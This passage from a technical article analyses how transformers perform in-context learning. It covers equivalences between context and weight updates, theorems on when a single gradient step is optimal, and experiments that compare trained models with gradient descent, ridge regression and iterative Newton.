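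One gradient step from zero, at a learning rate of 1, gives the weights $\Delta w=(1,-0.5)$. The context vector for a query $x$ is then zero except in the label slot, where it equals $\Delta w\cdot x$, the prediction after that step. Putting this into the formula for the smallest update gives

$$\frac{(\Delta w\cdot x)\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

which is the part of the gradient step that points along the query:

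| Query | Smallest update | Prediction with that update | Prediction with the full gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The update for the query (1, 1) raises the second weight, whereas the gradient step lowers it. The update gives the correct prediction only for that query. For (1, 0), it gives 0.25 instead of 1.

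In this example, the gradient step itself is a single update that solves the matching equation for every query $x$. This is possible because $W\delta$ is a linear function of $a$ as the query varies, which is not guaranteed in a softmax transformer. So although an update exists for each query, whether one update can work for many queries depends on the model.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, provide some evidence on it. They ran Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, with and without an instruction on a set of example completions. At each layer they averaged the context vectors into one bias change and used least squares to fit one matrix to all the separate updates. They then removed the instruction and tested the modified model:

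| Task | Accuracy with the prompt (%) | Accuracy with one fixed update (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply a list of numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate Spanish words to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Translate French words to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Recall 32 invented dictionary entries | 100 | 91 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic tasks, so a single update can sometimes replace the instruction entirely. For capitals, the update loses about two fifths of the accuracy. In the dictionary task, performance also fell sharply when the questions used a different template from the one used to compute the update. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, so some of the loss may come from the fitting method. The fit is an iterative procedure, with batches, a learning rate and a penalty on large weights. Its success shows that such an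 update can be trained from the model's activations, but it remains unclear whether the forward pass uses anything like it.

### Blocks in current language models

The original theorem needs a bias in the last layer to account for the skip connection, but several current models have no such biases and also normalise their activations at various points. Two extensions cover these cases.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers transformer blocks that normalise before both attention and the feed-forward network. Its result applies to any block and to the output at any position in the prompt, but it still assumes the blocks have bias terms and covers one step of text generation. In a five-block transformer trained on regression, the result closely matched the real outputs.

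The result extends to any position, which shows how permissive the identity is. The right-hand side of the paper's equation always contains the query alone, even when the output to reproduce belongs to an earlier token. The update must therefore make up for both the missing context and the difference between the two tokens. A rank-one change can do this because it can map any nonzero vector to any chosen vector. So the existence of an update is not evidence that the model has learned something from the context.

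Innocenti and Achour also compared the directions of the updates. The pattern of similarity between positions looked alike across blocks, but the updates for the last token had no consistent relation from one block to another. This lack of relation is weak evidence either way about whether successive layers take successive steps on one problem, because the hidden units of different blocks have no common order, so equivalent changes in two blocks could look unrelated when compared entry by entry.

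*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in models without biases, an exact weight update can replace the context if the feed-forward network has two properties and the relevant activations are not zero. The inner part of the network must be input-controllable, meaning that a change to its parameters can make up for any change in its input. The outer part must be output-controllable, meaning that a change to its parameters can shift its output by any desired vector. The result covers the Llama, Falcon, Mistral and Qwen families, as well as models that route each token to a few of many "expert" networks.

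Gemma's blocks are harder to handle because they normalise the feed-forward output and then multiply each entry by a trained scale. The update has to change this scale to produce the shift that a bias would otherwise provide. Computing the change means dividing the context vector by the network's output entry by entry, which becomes unstable when an output entry is close to zero. If the scale were fixed, no exact update would exist in general, because the normalised output has a maximum length and the context vector may be longer than any change within that limit. Goldwaser and colleagues prove this and note that no model in use has a block with a fixed scale.

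They tested the method on Gemma 3 and Falcon-7B with short writing prompts, such as a request for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At every step they computed new weights that absorbed the prompt and all the text so far, then compared the modified model's next-token prediction with the original's. If the two disagreed, both models continued from the original's token. In 32-bit arithmetic the predicted tokens always matched. In the less precise 16-bit format common in practice, Gemma's agreement fell to 87.5%, and a more stable formula that relies less on the scale restored it to 100%. Falcon's tokens matched in both formats. The identity therefore holds in real language models, but each token needs a new set of weights.

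Goldwaser and colleagues write that an exact compression of context into weights does not show that the transformer runs this learning algorithm. Two details in their work support this. First, infinitely many updates give the same output, and in principle the final layer alone could absorb the whole context, although numerical errors make that impractical. The identity therefore can't locate the learning in any particular layer. Second, when they write their updates as gradient steps, the loss at each step includes an activation computed from the full context. An online learner could not take the first step, because it would need tokens it has not yet read.

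### Scores in place of labels

In some prompts, the examples have no correct labels. For instance, a user may show a model several of its earlier answers to one question, each with a score, and ask for a better one. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, argue that attention over such a prompt resembles REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that samples outputs and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. REINFORCE usually first subtracts a baseline, such as the mean score, from each score, so that outputs scoring below the baseline become less likely.

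Unlike the rewriting identity, this result depends on handmade weights. Each token holds an output's embedding $y_i$ and its score $r_i$. The key matrix keeps only the score, the value matrix keeps only the embedding, and the query's score slot contains 1. Linear attention then adds

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,y_i$$

to the hidden state $h$ from which the model predicts its output. In the simplest output layer, where the probability of an output grows with the exponential of $h\cdot y$, the gradient of $\log P(y_i)$ with respect to $h$ is $y_i-\bar y$. Here $\bar y$ is the average embedding under the current probabilities. A REINFORCE step on $h$ is therefore

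$$\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\sum_i r_i\,y_i-\bar y\sum_i r_i\Big).$$

If the scores sum to zero, the last term vanishes and the two expressions are equal. With raw scores they differ. For example, two outputs might have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Centring changes the scores to 0.1 and −0.1, and the step moves towards the better output and away from the worse one. With the raw scores, attention moves $h$ towards both by almost the same amount. Kaneko and Baldwin state that the equality requires scores that sum to zero and an output map that is the identity, and they call the general case a structural analogy. They also bound how far one such update can shift the output probabilities. This bound follows from the limited size of the update and does not mean that the model optimises a penalised objective.

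The experiments use raw scores, so they test the looser analogy. They covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and each prompt contained eight of the model's own outputs with their scores. The rank correlation between an output's score and the rise in its log-probability was between 0.44 and 0.74, and shuffling the scores reduced it to about zero. Halving the output of attention heads that closely tracked the scores weakened the correlation by 31–42%, while halving the output of randomly chosen heads changed it by at most 4%. This is good causal evidence that the models use the scores and that particular heads carry them.

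The positive correlation is weaker evidence that the models perform a policy-gradient step, since any method that favours high-scoring examples would produce one. The more direct test compares the changes in log-probability with those from one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, exceeded 0.45 for every model and task. At 0.45, only about a fifth of the squared length of either change lies along the direction of the other.

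Kaneko and Baldwin also varied the number of scored examples from 2 to 32 and found that the change in log-probability per example fell roughly as $1/N$. They take this as support for the $\eta/N$ factor in their construction. But the earlier objection from shot number applies to this factor too, and softmax attention would produce a similar decline without any policy gradient, because it divides its weight among the examples.

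## Theorems on the best single step, and how it depends on the number of examples

The handmade weights don't show whether training favours a gradient step or how large the step should be. In mid-2023, three groups answered both questions for a single linear layer trained on regression prompts. The weights with the lowest training loss make the layer take one gradient step from zero, and the best learning rate depends on the number of examples in the prompt. A few lines of algebra for the simplest case show where this dependence comes from.

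### The simplest case in full

Suppose each prompt has $n$ demonstrations and each input has $d$ coordinates. Every coordinate of the inputs and of the true weight vector $w$ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The labels have no noise, so $y_i=w^{\top}x_i$. A linear model starts at zero and takes one step on the average gradient with learning rate $h$. Its first weight becomes $h\,g_1$, where

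$$g_1=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_{i1}=w_1\Big(\frac1n\sum_i x_{i1}^2\Big)+\sum_{k=2}^{d}w_k\Big(\frac1n\sum_i x_{ik}x_{i1}\Big).$$

With endless demonstrations, the bracket after $w_1$ would equal 1 and all the others would equal 0, so $g_1$ would be exactly $w_1$. With only $n$ demonstrations, $g_1$ misses $w_1$ by a random amount, which is the gradient noise. The bracket after $w_1$ has variance $2/n$, because the square of a standard normal number has variance 2. Each of the other $d-1$ brackets has variance $1/n$. The true weights have variance 1, so the gradient noise has variance

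$$\frac{2}{n}+\frac{d-1}{n}=\frac{d+1}{n}.$$

The expected squared error of the first weight is therefore

$$(1-h)^2+h^2\,\frac{d+1}{n}\;=\;1-2h+h^2\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\Big).$$

Every other weight has the same expected error. The formula also gives the error of the prediction for a new input, relative to the error of always predicting 0. A value of 1 means that the demonstrations did not reduce the error, and a value above 1 means that they increased it.

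The term $(1-h)^2$ is the error from stopping short of the true weights, and it shrinks as $h$ approaches 1. The other term is the gradient noise that the step carries into the weights, and it grows with $h$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

$$h=\frac{n}{n+d+1},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}.$$

For inputs with 20 coordinates, this gives:

| Demonstrations | Best learning rate | Error |
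|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The best step is smaller with fewer demonstrations because less of the gradient is signal. In a handful of random inputs, different coordinates are correlated by chance, so the gradient for one coordinate includes some of the effect of the others on the label. With five demonstrations, this noise has variance 4.2 in each coordinate, while the true weights have variance 1. A full step with $h=1$ would therefore give an error of 4.2. Reducing the step to 0.19 removes about four fifths of the signal but divides the variance of the noise by 27.

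The limits of a single step matter much more with 20 demonstrations than with five. Some error is unavoidable at low shot numbers. Five equations cannot determine 20 unknowns, so even the best possible method has an expected error of $1-n/d$, or 0.75, at five shots. A single well-chosen step is close to that, at 0.81. At 20 shots the demonstrations determine $w$ exactly, so least squares has no error, while the best single step still has an error of 0.51.

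### What the three papers prove

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) finds the best weights when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) adds label noise and nonlinear tasks. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) proves that training can reach the best weights.

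All three papers assume a single head of linear attention, tokens that each hold an input and its label, and a new task for every prompt. They also assume an unlimited supply of training prompts of one fixed length, with a squared-error loss on the query's label alone. The remaining assumptions differ:

| Result | Inputs | True function | Label noise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Normal, any covariance $\Sigma$ | Linear, weights standard normal | None | One preconditioned step is a global minimum of the training loss |
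| Mahankali and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Standard normal | Linear, weights standard normal | Normal | Every global minimum is one plain step |
| Mahankali and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Normal, covariance $\Sigma$ | Linear, weights normal with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Normal | Every global minimum is one step with a preconditioner proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
| Mahankali and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Standard normal | Random and possibly nonlinear, with no preferred direction or sign | Normal | Every global minimum is one plain step on a linear model |
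| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | Normal, any invertible covariance | Linear, weights standard normal | None | Training from a suitable start converges to a global minimum |

In the theorem of Ahn and colleagues, the preconditioner multiplies the gradient along each principal direction of the inputs by its own rate. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, the best rate is

$$a_i=\frac{1}{\lambda_i+\frac1n\big(\lambda_i+\sum_k\lambda_k\big)}.$$

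When every variance is 1, this rate equals $n/(n+d+1)$, as in the simplest case. As the number of demonstrations grows, it approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which corrects for larger gradients along directions in which the inputs vary more. For two directions with variances 4 and 1, the ideal rates with infinitely many demonstrations are 0.25 and 1. With five demonstrations they are 0.17 and 0.45, so the rate falls by about a third in the high-variance direction and by more than half in the other, where the signal is weaker. Ahn and colleagues compare the extra term to a regulariser that gets stronger as the sample gets smaller.

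This trade-off depends on the distribution of the true weights. In Theorem 2, Mahankali and colleagues assume that the true weights are larger along directions in which the inputs vary less. Every direction then contributes equally to the labels, and a change of coordinates reduces the problem to the simplest case. The best preconditioner is therefore proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ at every shot number, and only its scale changes.

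Label noise also makes the best step smaller. The layer in Mahankali and colleagues sums its terms without dividing by $n$, and they give its best coefficient as a ratio of two averages. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, this ratio is $1/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$. Multiplying by $n$ gives the learning rate for an averaged gradient, $n/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$, which is again $n/(n+d+1)$ when there is no noise. The noise variance adds to the $d+1$ in the denominator, so label noise reduces the best step in the same way as random variation in the inputs. With 20 coordinates, noise as strong as the signal ($\sigma^2=20$) lowers the best five-shot rate from 0.19 to 0.11.

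The proof also explains why the answer is a gradient step. It first shows that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge-regression solution, which is the best possible predictor here. The layer cannot match that solution, because ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, and one layer of linear attention computes only sums of products. Symmetry then rules out most of those sums. Flipping the sign of every label should flip the sign of the prediction, so only sums of labels times inputs are useful. Rotating all the inputs leaves the training distribution unchanged, so every direction should get the same learning rate, and that rate is the only number left to choose.

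The argument does not depend on the true function being linear, which makes Theorem 3 possible. Even if the tasks were random neural networks of any depth, the best layer would still take one gradient step on a linear model. This limits what one can infer from finding a gradient step in a trained layer, because the architecture allows little else. "Optimal" here means the best that one layer of linear attention can achieve, which can be far from the best possible method, as the error of 0.51 at 20 shots shows.

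The training loss is not convex, so training may not reach a global minimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the layer's own weights converges to the same solution that Ahn and colleagues describe. Their proof requires the starting weights to be small and to already have the right block structure, in which the attention scores compare only inputs and the output passes on only labels. They leave other starting points open.

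Unlimited training prompts are another idealisation. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derive an exact error formula for a simplified linear layer with limited training data, in the limit of high-dimensional inputs. In that limit, the error depends on the shot number relative to $d$, the number of training prompts relative to $d^2$, and the number of distinct training tasks relative to $d$. With more than $d^2$ training prompts, the effective noise level in their formula is the sum of the label noise and the average task variance, divided by the number of demonstrations per input dimension. Scarce demonstrations and noisy labels therefore again enter as one sum. With fewer than $d^2$ training prompts, a further term raises the effective noise.

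### When the test prompt has a different length

The best learning rate depends on the shot number, but a trained layer has fixed weights. Suppose training uses prompts of $N$ demonstrations and the test prompt has $M$. A layer that divides its sum by the actual number of demonstrations keeps the rate $h=N/(N+d+1)$, and its error at test time is

$$(1-h)^2+h^2\,\frac{d+1}{M}.$$

The general error formula of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett reduces to this expression when the inputs are standard normal and the labels have no noise.

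A layer that sums instead keeps a fixed coefficient of $1/(N+d+1)$, so its effective learning rate is $M/(N+d+1)$. The table shows the errors of both layers after training at 40 shots, again with 20 coordinates:

| Demonstrations at test | Best rate for that number | Averaging layer | Summing layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.92 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
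| 40 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

At five shots, the averaging layer does much worse than a layer that ignores the demonstrations. It takes a step of 0.66 when the best step is 0.19, so its prediction contains far too much gradient noise. The summing layer has only an eighth as many terms, which cuts its step to 0.08. This is smaller than the best step but adds little error. At 100 shots, the averaging layer does better than the summing layer. Its step is close to the best possible, while the summing layer overshoots so far that it barely improves on using no demonstrations.

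A layer fitted to one prompt length can therefore take a step of the wrong size at another. Whether this happens on short or long prompts depends on how the layer normalises its sum. The five-shot figures also separate the effect of gradient noise from that of an unsuitable step, which a measured error would combine. The gradient noise is the same in all three columns. With a suitable step, it leaves an error of 0.81, most of which no method could avoid. The rise from 0.81 to 1.92 comes entirely from using a step that suits 40 demonstrations.

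Zhang, Frei and Bartlett summarise their result as an error of order at most $1/M+1/N^2$. The $1/N^2$ part is the shortfall $(1-h)^2$, which remains however long the test prompt is. After training at 40 shots, the averaging layer recovers only 66% of the true weights even from an infinitely long test prompt, which leaves an error of 0.12. When test prompts are short, longer training prompts increase the error. At five test shots, the error is 0.81 after training at five shots, 1.92 after 40 and 2.90 after 100, and it approaches 4.2 as the training prompts grow without limit. The bound doesn't show this increase because it replaces $h$ with its largest possible value, 1, in the noise term.

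He et al. tested the mismatch by training one-layer models on prompts of 40 demonstrations with five-dimensional inputs, then testing them on prompts of 10 to 100. The error of linear attention, which had a fixed coefficient, began to rise once the prompt exceeded 40 demonstrations. This agrees well with the formula for a summing layer, which puts the lowest error at $N+(d+1)/2$ demonstrations, or 43 in their setting. The error of softmax attention kept falling up to 100 demonstrations, as expected for a layer that averages.

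Softmax does not remove the problem for short prompts. Its normalisation corrects for the number of terms in the sum, but a short prompt also needs a smaller step than a long one. The adaptive learning rate that Dragutinović and colleagues derive for softmax attention doesn't provide this smaller step, because it depends on the demonstrations' average closeness to the query and not on their number. The experiment by He and colleagues could not have shown the most severe errors, because their shortest test prompt had 10 shots. With five-dimensional inputs and training at 40 shots, the formula predicts that an averaging layer does worse than ignoring the demonstrations only when the prompt has fewer than five shots.

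Training on prompts of several lengths reduces the damage. Suppose half the training prompts have five demonstrations and half have 40, with 20 coordinates as before. The best single rate for an averaging layer is then 0.30, which gives an error of 0.87 at five shots and 0.54 at 40. Rates fitted to each length separately give 0.81 and 0.34. The layer no longer does harm at five shots, but it learns slowly from long prompts. A larger network could avoid this compromise by estimating the shot number and adjusting its step. Language models train on contexts of many lengths, so the figure of 1.92 shows what can go wrong but does not predict their error.

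### Softmax attention

He and colleagues extend the optimality result to softmax layers with at least two heads. They replace the training loss with an approximation that becomes accurate for long prompts, and they consider layers whose active heads all have attention scores of the same size, some positive and some negative. The minimum is a debiased gradient step with learning rate

$$\frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)\,d/n},$$

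where $\sigma^2$ is now the noise variance relative to that of the signal. Without noise this is $n/(n+d)$, which differs from the rate for linear attention only by the 1 in the denominator. For 40 demonstrations, five coordinates and a noise level of 0.1, the formula gives 0.879. The two-head layer that He and colleagues trained in this setting had an effective rate of 0.887.

With a single head, the layer cannot cancel the constant part of the softmax, so its best weights produce a kernel smoother instead of a gradient step. Minimising the approximate loss for one head gives an error of the same form as for two heads, but with $d/n$ multiplied by $e$. A single softmax head therefore needs about 2.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same error, as long as the prompts are long enough for the approximation to hold.

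This fits the experiments of Boursier and Boyer, in which a single layer of linear attention beat a softmax layer at every prompt length they tried, by a margin that narrowed as prompts grew. They also prove that gradient flow on a softmax layer, starting from the same kind of weights as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett require, reaches an error arbitrarily close to the optimum if the prompts are long enough. This is because the training gradients, like the outputs, approach those of linear attention as prompts grow, so the two layers stay close throughout training. The theorem allows inputs with any invertible covariance, whereas earlier convergence proofs for softmax needed equal variance in all directions. But Boursier and Boyer do not calculate how long the prompts must be, so their theorem gives no guarantee for prompts with five or 20 demonstrations.

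Ahn and colleagues study a different nonlinearity, the ReLU, which sets negative attention scores to zero, so demonstrations whose inputs point away from the query have no effect. They find the exact best coefficient for standard normal inputs, with one restriction on the attention weights. The resulting error is $(2d+3)/(n+2d+3)$. With 20 coordinates, this is 0.90 at five shots and 0.30 at 100, compared with 0.81 and 0.17 for linear attention. The ReLU layer needs roughly twice as many demonstrations to reach the same error because it discards about half of them.

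### Several layers

The results are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues prove that, with standard normal inputs, a network of two linear layers reaches its lowest loss by taking two gradient steps with a separate rate for each coordinate. They assume that each layer updates only the labels, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, and that the preconditioners are symmetric matrices.

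For more than two layers, Ahn and colleagues show only that certain weights are critical points of the training loss, or come arbitrarily close to being so. The loss has zero gradient at a critical point but need not be at its minimum, and they show that it can have several such points. At the ones they analyse, each layer takes a step preconditioned by $\Sigma^{-1}$. If the layers may also update the inputs, each layer can make the variances of the inputs more equal, so that later gradient steps converge faster. When they trained three-layer linear transformers, the weights moved towards these patterns and the loss approached zero, which suggests that the critical points are minima.

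Assuming that the preconditioner is symmetric can rule out the best one. *Context Collapse* analyses two linear layers that share one set of weights, with two-dimensional inputs and without this assumption. With fewer than 15 demonstrations, the best preconditioner is diagonal and only rescales the gradient. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient, which a symmetric preconditioner of this kind cannot do. The shot number can therefore change the form of the best algorithm as well as its step size.

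No comparable result covers language models, which have many softmax attention layers trained together. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reviews the convergence theorems for softmax attention and finds that almost all concern a single layer. The two exceptions it lists apply to sequences generated from discrete causal graphs, and both assume the layers are trained one at a time.

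## Experiments on small transformers trained on regression

The theorems above cover only a few simplified layers, so experiments are needed to find out what a standard transformer learns. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer with 9.5 million parameters on the regression problem described earlier, with 20-dimensional inputs and no label noise. They started from random weights and trained for 500,000 steps, using 64 new prompts at each step. The loss included the prediction at every point in the prompt, so training covered every shot number up to 40.

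On their error scale, as in the previous section, always predicting 0 scores 1. The results are therefore directly comparable:

| Demonstrations | Best single gradient step | Trained transformer | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.0006 | 0 |

The full model is clearly not taking a single plain gradient step. One baseline in the same experiment estimates the weights by averaging the products of labels and inputs, which is one gradient step from zero at a learning rate of 1, and it did far worse than the transformer.

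Twelve plain gradient steps, one for each layer, would not be enough either. If there are as many demonstrations as input dimensions, the dimension is large, and the learning rates are the same for every prompt, $K$ steps from zero leave an error of at least $1/(K+1)$. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ (the rate at which the gradient changes), the fraction of the error that remains is the product of the factors $1-\eta_k\lambda$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. The smallest mean square this product can have over the spectrum of a large random matrix is $1/(K+1)$. This bound is 0.5 for one step, close to the exact 0.51 for 20 dimensions, and about 0.08 for twelve steps. Reaching 0.02 takes about 50 steps.

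Memorizing the training tasks doesn't explain the result. Training covered 32 million weight vectors, but even the one that best fit a new task would give an error of around 0.2.

With fewer than 20 demonstrations, many weight vectors fit the prompt perfectly, and least squares gives the shortest. Garg and colleagues found that the transformer behaved the same way. The derivative of its prediction with respect to the query pointed almost exactly along the part of the true weights that the demonstrations determine, and its error stayed close to that of least squares at every shot number. A deep model trained on all prompt lengths can therefore avoid the errors that a badly sized step causes in a single layer on short prompts.

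These results don't show how the model reaches its answer, because gradient descent that starts from zero and runs long enough also converges to the smallest-norm weights that fit the examples exactly.

### One linear layer against one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues began with a case in which the gradient-descent account makes exact predictions. They trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with 10 demonstrations and 10-dimensional inputs, drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1. They compared it with the handmade layer from their construction, whose only free parameter is the learning rate, which they tuned on 10,000 tasks. They measured both layers' losses on 10,000 validation tasks, the distance between their predictions, and the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query. Both layers are linear in the query, so each derivative is the weight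 vector of the model the layer implicitly fits. The losses were the same, and the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors was almost 1.

Agreement between the trained transformer and one step of gradient descent is more informative here than in most such comparisons, because one step predicts poorly. By the algebra of the previous section, the best single step in this setting leaves about half the error of always predicting 0. With errors this large, two methods could make very different predictions, so their agreement can't be explained by both being close to the truth.

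The layer's two trained matrix products also looked like the handmade ones after von Oswald and colleagues corrected for a constant factor that can move between the products without changing the layer's output. When they averaged the trained and handmade weights, the resulting layer had the same loss as either original. Averaging the weights of two networks that compute different things would normally increase the loss.

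They then tested the layer outside its training range. Doubling the range of the inputs quadruples the effective learning rate, and the error of a single gradient descent step rises from about half to about five times the error of always predicting 0. Least squares would be unaffected, because it solves for the weights at any input scale. The trained layer deteriorated along with gradient descent. I think this shared failure is the best behavioural evidence in the paper, because the training objective does not reward it.

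The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent when von Oswald and colleagues applied it repeatedly. Its loss soon diverged, as did that of gradient descent at the learning rate tuned for one step. When the researchers reduced every update to three quarters of its size, both methods lowered the loss steadily for 50 repetitions.

The match with gradient descent weakens as the layer becomes more like those in language models. A single softmax head could not reach the loss of one gradient step. Adding a second head removed most of the gap, and in the trained weights the two heads cancelled each other's offset. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, lowered both accuracy and agreement with gradient descent.

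In another variation, where inputs and labels had separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token. This fits the paper's construction, in which the first layer only copies labels.

### Deeper linear networks correct for curvature

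With two or more linear layers, the trained networks beat the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe the difference with one extra number, $\gamma$. Write $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}$ for the matrix that holds the curvature of the inner loss. Besides updating the labels, each layer also changes every input:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma S)\,x_j .$$

The combined method is called GD++. The change to the inputs turns a curvature of $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large curvatures more than small ones. For example, with $\gamma=0.1$, curvatures of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to 1.8. At the best fixed learning rate, a plain gradient descent step then leaves 28% of the error in the worst direction, compared with 60% before.

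For a two-layer network whose layers share their weights, GD++ matched the trained model in loss, in implied weights and on inputs outside the training range, and averaging the trained and handmade weights again did not raise the loss. For a five-layer network with separate weights, GD++ needed a different learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer. With those ten numbers, it aligned almost perfectly with the network, and both had a loss close to zero, but averaging the weights raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that their correction for scale is too simple for several independent layers. Without a better correction, the evidence for deeper networks comes mainly from their predictions.

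The same approach extends to curves. In one experiment, each prompt contained 10 points from a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase, and the model was a feed-forward network followed by one linear attention layer. This model closely matched a feed-forward network trained to fit each new wave after a single gradient step on its output layer. The gradient-descent account predicts this match if the feed-forward part supplies features and the attention layer performs the gradient step.

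### Which textbook method does a standard transformer resemble?

Akyürek and colleagues compared standard softmax transformers with several textbook regression methods. Their main model had 16 layers and was trained on prompts of 40 input-label pairs with eight-dimensional inputs. They measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of each method. They also fitted a linear model to the transformer's predictions on many queries and compared the fitted weights with those each method would produce. On both measures, the transformer was very close to least squares at almost every shot number, and much further from nearest neighbours, one gradient step and a single pass of gradient descent through the demonstrations.

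With noisy labels, the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances, and each time the transformer's predictions most closely matched those of ridge regression with this optimal penalty. The transformer had therefore learned a correction for noise suited to its training data.

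Smaller models behaved differently. On noiseless problems with fewer demonstrations than dimensions, the closest method changed with depth:

| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the fit was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

A network that took more gradient steps as it got deeper could produce the same table. Gradient descent that stops early underfits the directions of low curvature, much as ridge regression does, and gradient descent that runs to convergence reaches least squares. The comparison can't distinguish this from a change to another algorithm, because the candidates did not include several gradient steps on the full set of demonstrations.

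The results on width give more evidence about the mechanism. A hidden size of 16 was enough for a network to behave much like ridge regression on eight-dimensional inputs, and 32 was enough on 16-dimensional inputs. The handmade ridge program in the same paper needs a hidden size that grows with the square of the input dimension, so the trained networks must use a more compact method.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small networks trained to recover a chosen quantity from a model's activations, on a model that solved four-dimensional problems. The sum of labels times inputs became recoverable around layer 7, and the least-squares weights around layer 12. Probes did significantly worse at recovering the sum from a control model whose tasks all used the same weight vector, so the power of the probes doesn't fully explain the result.

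The order of the two quantities fits gradient descent and a direct solution equally well. The sum of labels times inputs is, up to a constant, the first gradient step from zero. Least squares multiplies that same sum by the inverse of $S$, so a program that solves the problem directly would normally compute the sum first too. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain a quantity, and the later layers may not use it.

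### The case for a second-order method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that trained transformers do something much closer to a second-order method than a first-order one. First-order methods use only the gradient, while second-order methods also use the curvature, which lets them take long steps where the loss curves gently and short ones where it curves sharply.

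Their main comparison is with iterative Newton, a method that improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$ by repeating

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k .$$

Multiplying $M_k$ by the sum of labels times inputs gives the current weights. Each iteration squares the remaining error, while a gradient step multiplies it by a constant. Suppose a gradient step leaves 90% of the error along some direction, and that $M_0$ is the same learning rate times the identity:

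| Steps | Error left by gradient descent | Error left by iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.000001 |

From this starting point, $k$ Newton iterations produce exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps. (Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$, which changes the first estimate but not the squaring.) Newton's method can therefore follow the same path as gradient descent in far fewer steps, so the way to distinguish them is to measure progress from layer to layer.

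Fu and colleagues used the same training set-up as Garg and colleagues. They froze the trained 12-layer model and fitted a new linear readout to each layer, which gave a prediction for every depth. For each layer they then looked for the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, whose errors were most similar to the layer's own. The approximate best matches include:

| Layer | Newton iterations | Gradient steps |
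|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 200 |
| 9 | 20 | 900 |

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponds to about three more Newton iterations, whereas the matching number of gradient descent steps grows roughly exponentially. Even conjugate gradient, a faster method that avoids computing the full curvature, needs about 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps to match layers 3, 4, 5 and 6. The similarity scores separate the methods much less. At the last layer, they reach 0.99 both for Newton and for gradient descent with over a thousand steps, so the stronger evidence for Newton is how the matching step counts grow from layer to layer.

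The comparison can also be used to distinguish between architectures. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that keeps a limited running memory as it reads a sequence, on the same prompts. Its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, and its predictions did not improve from layer to layer.

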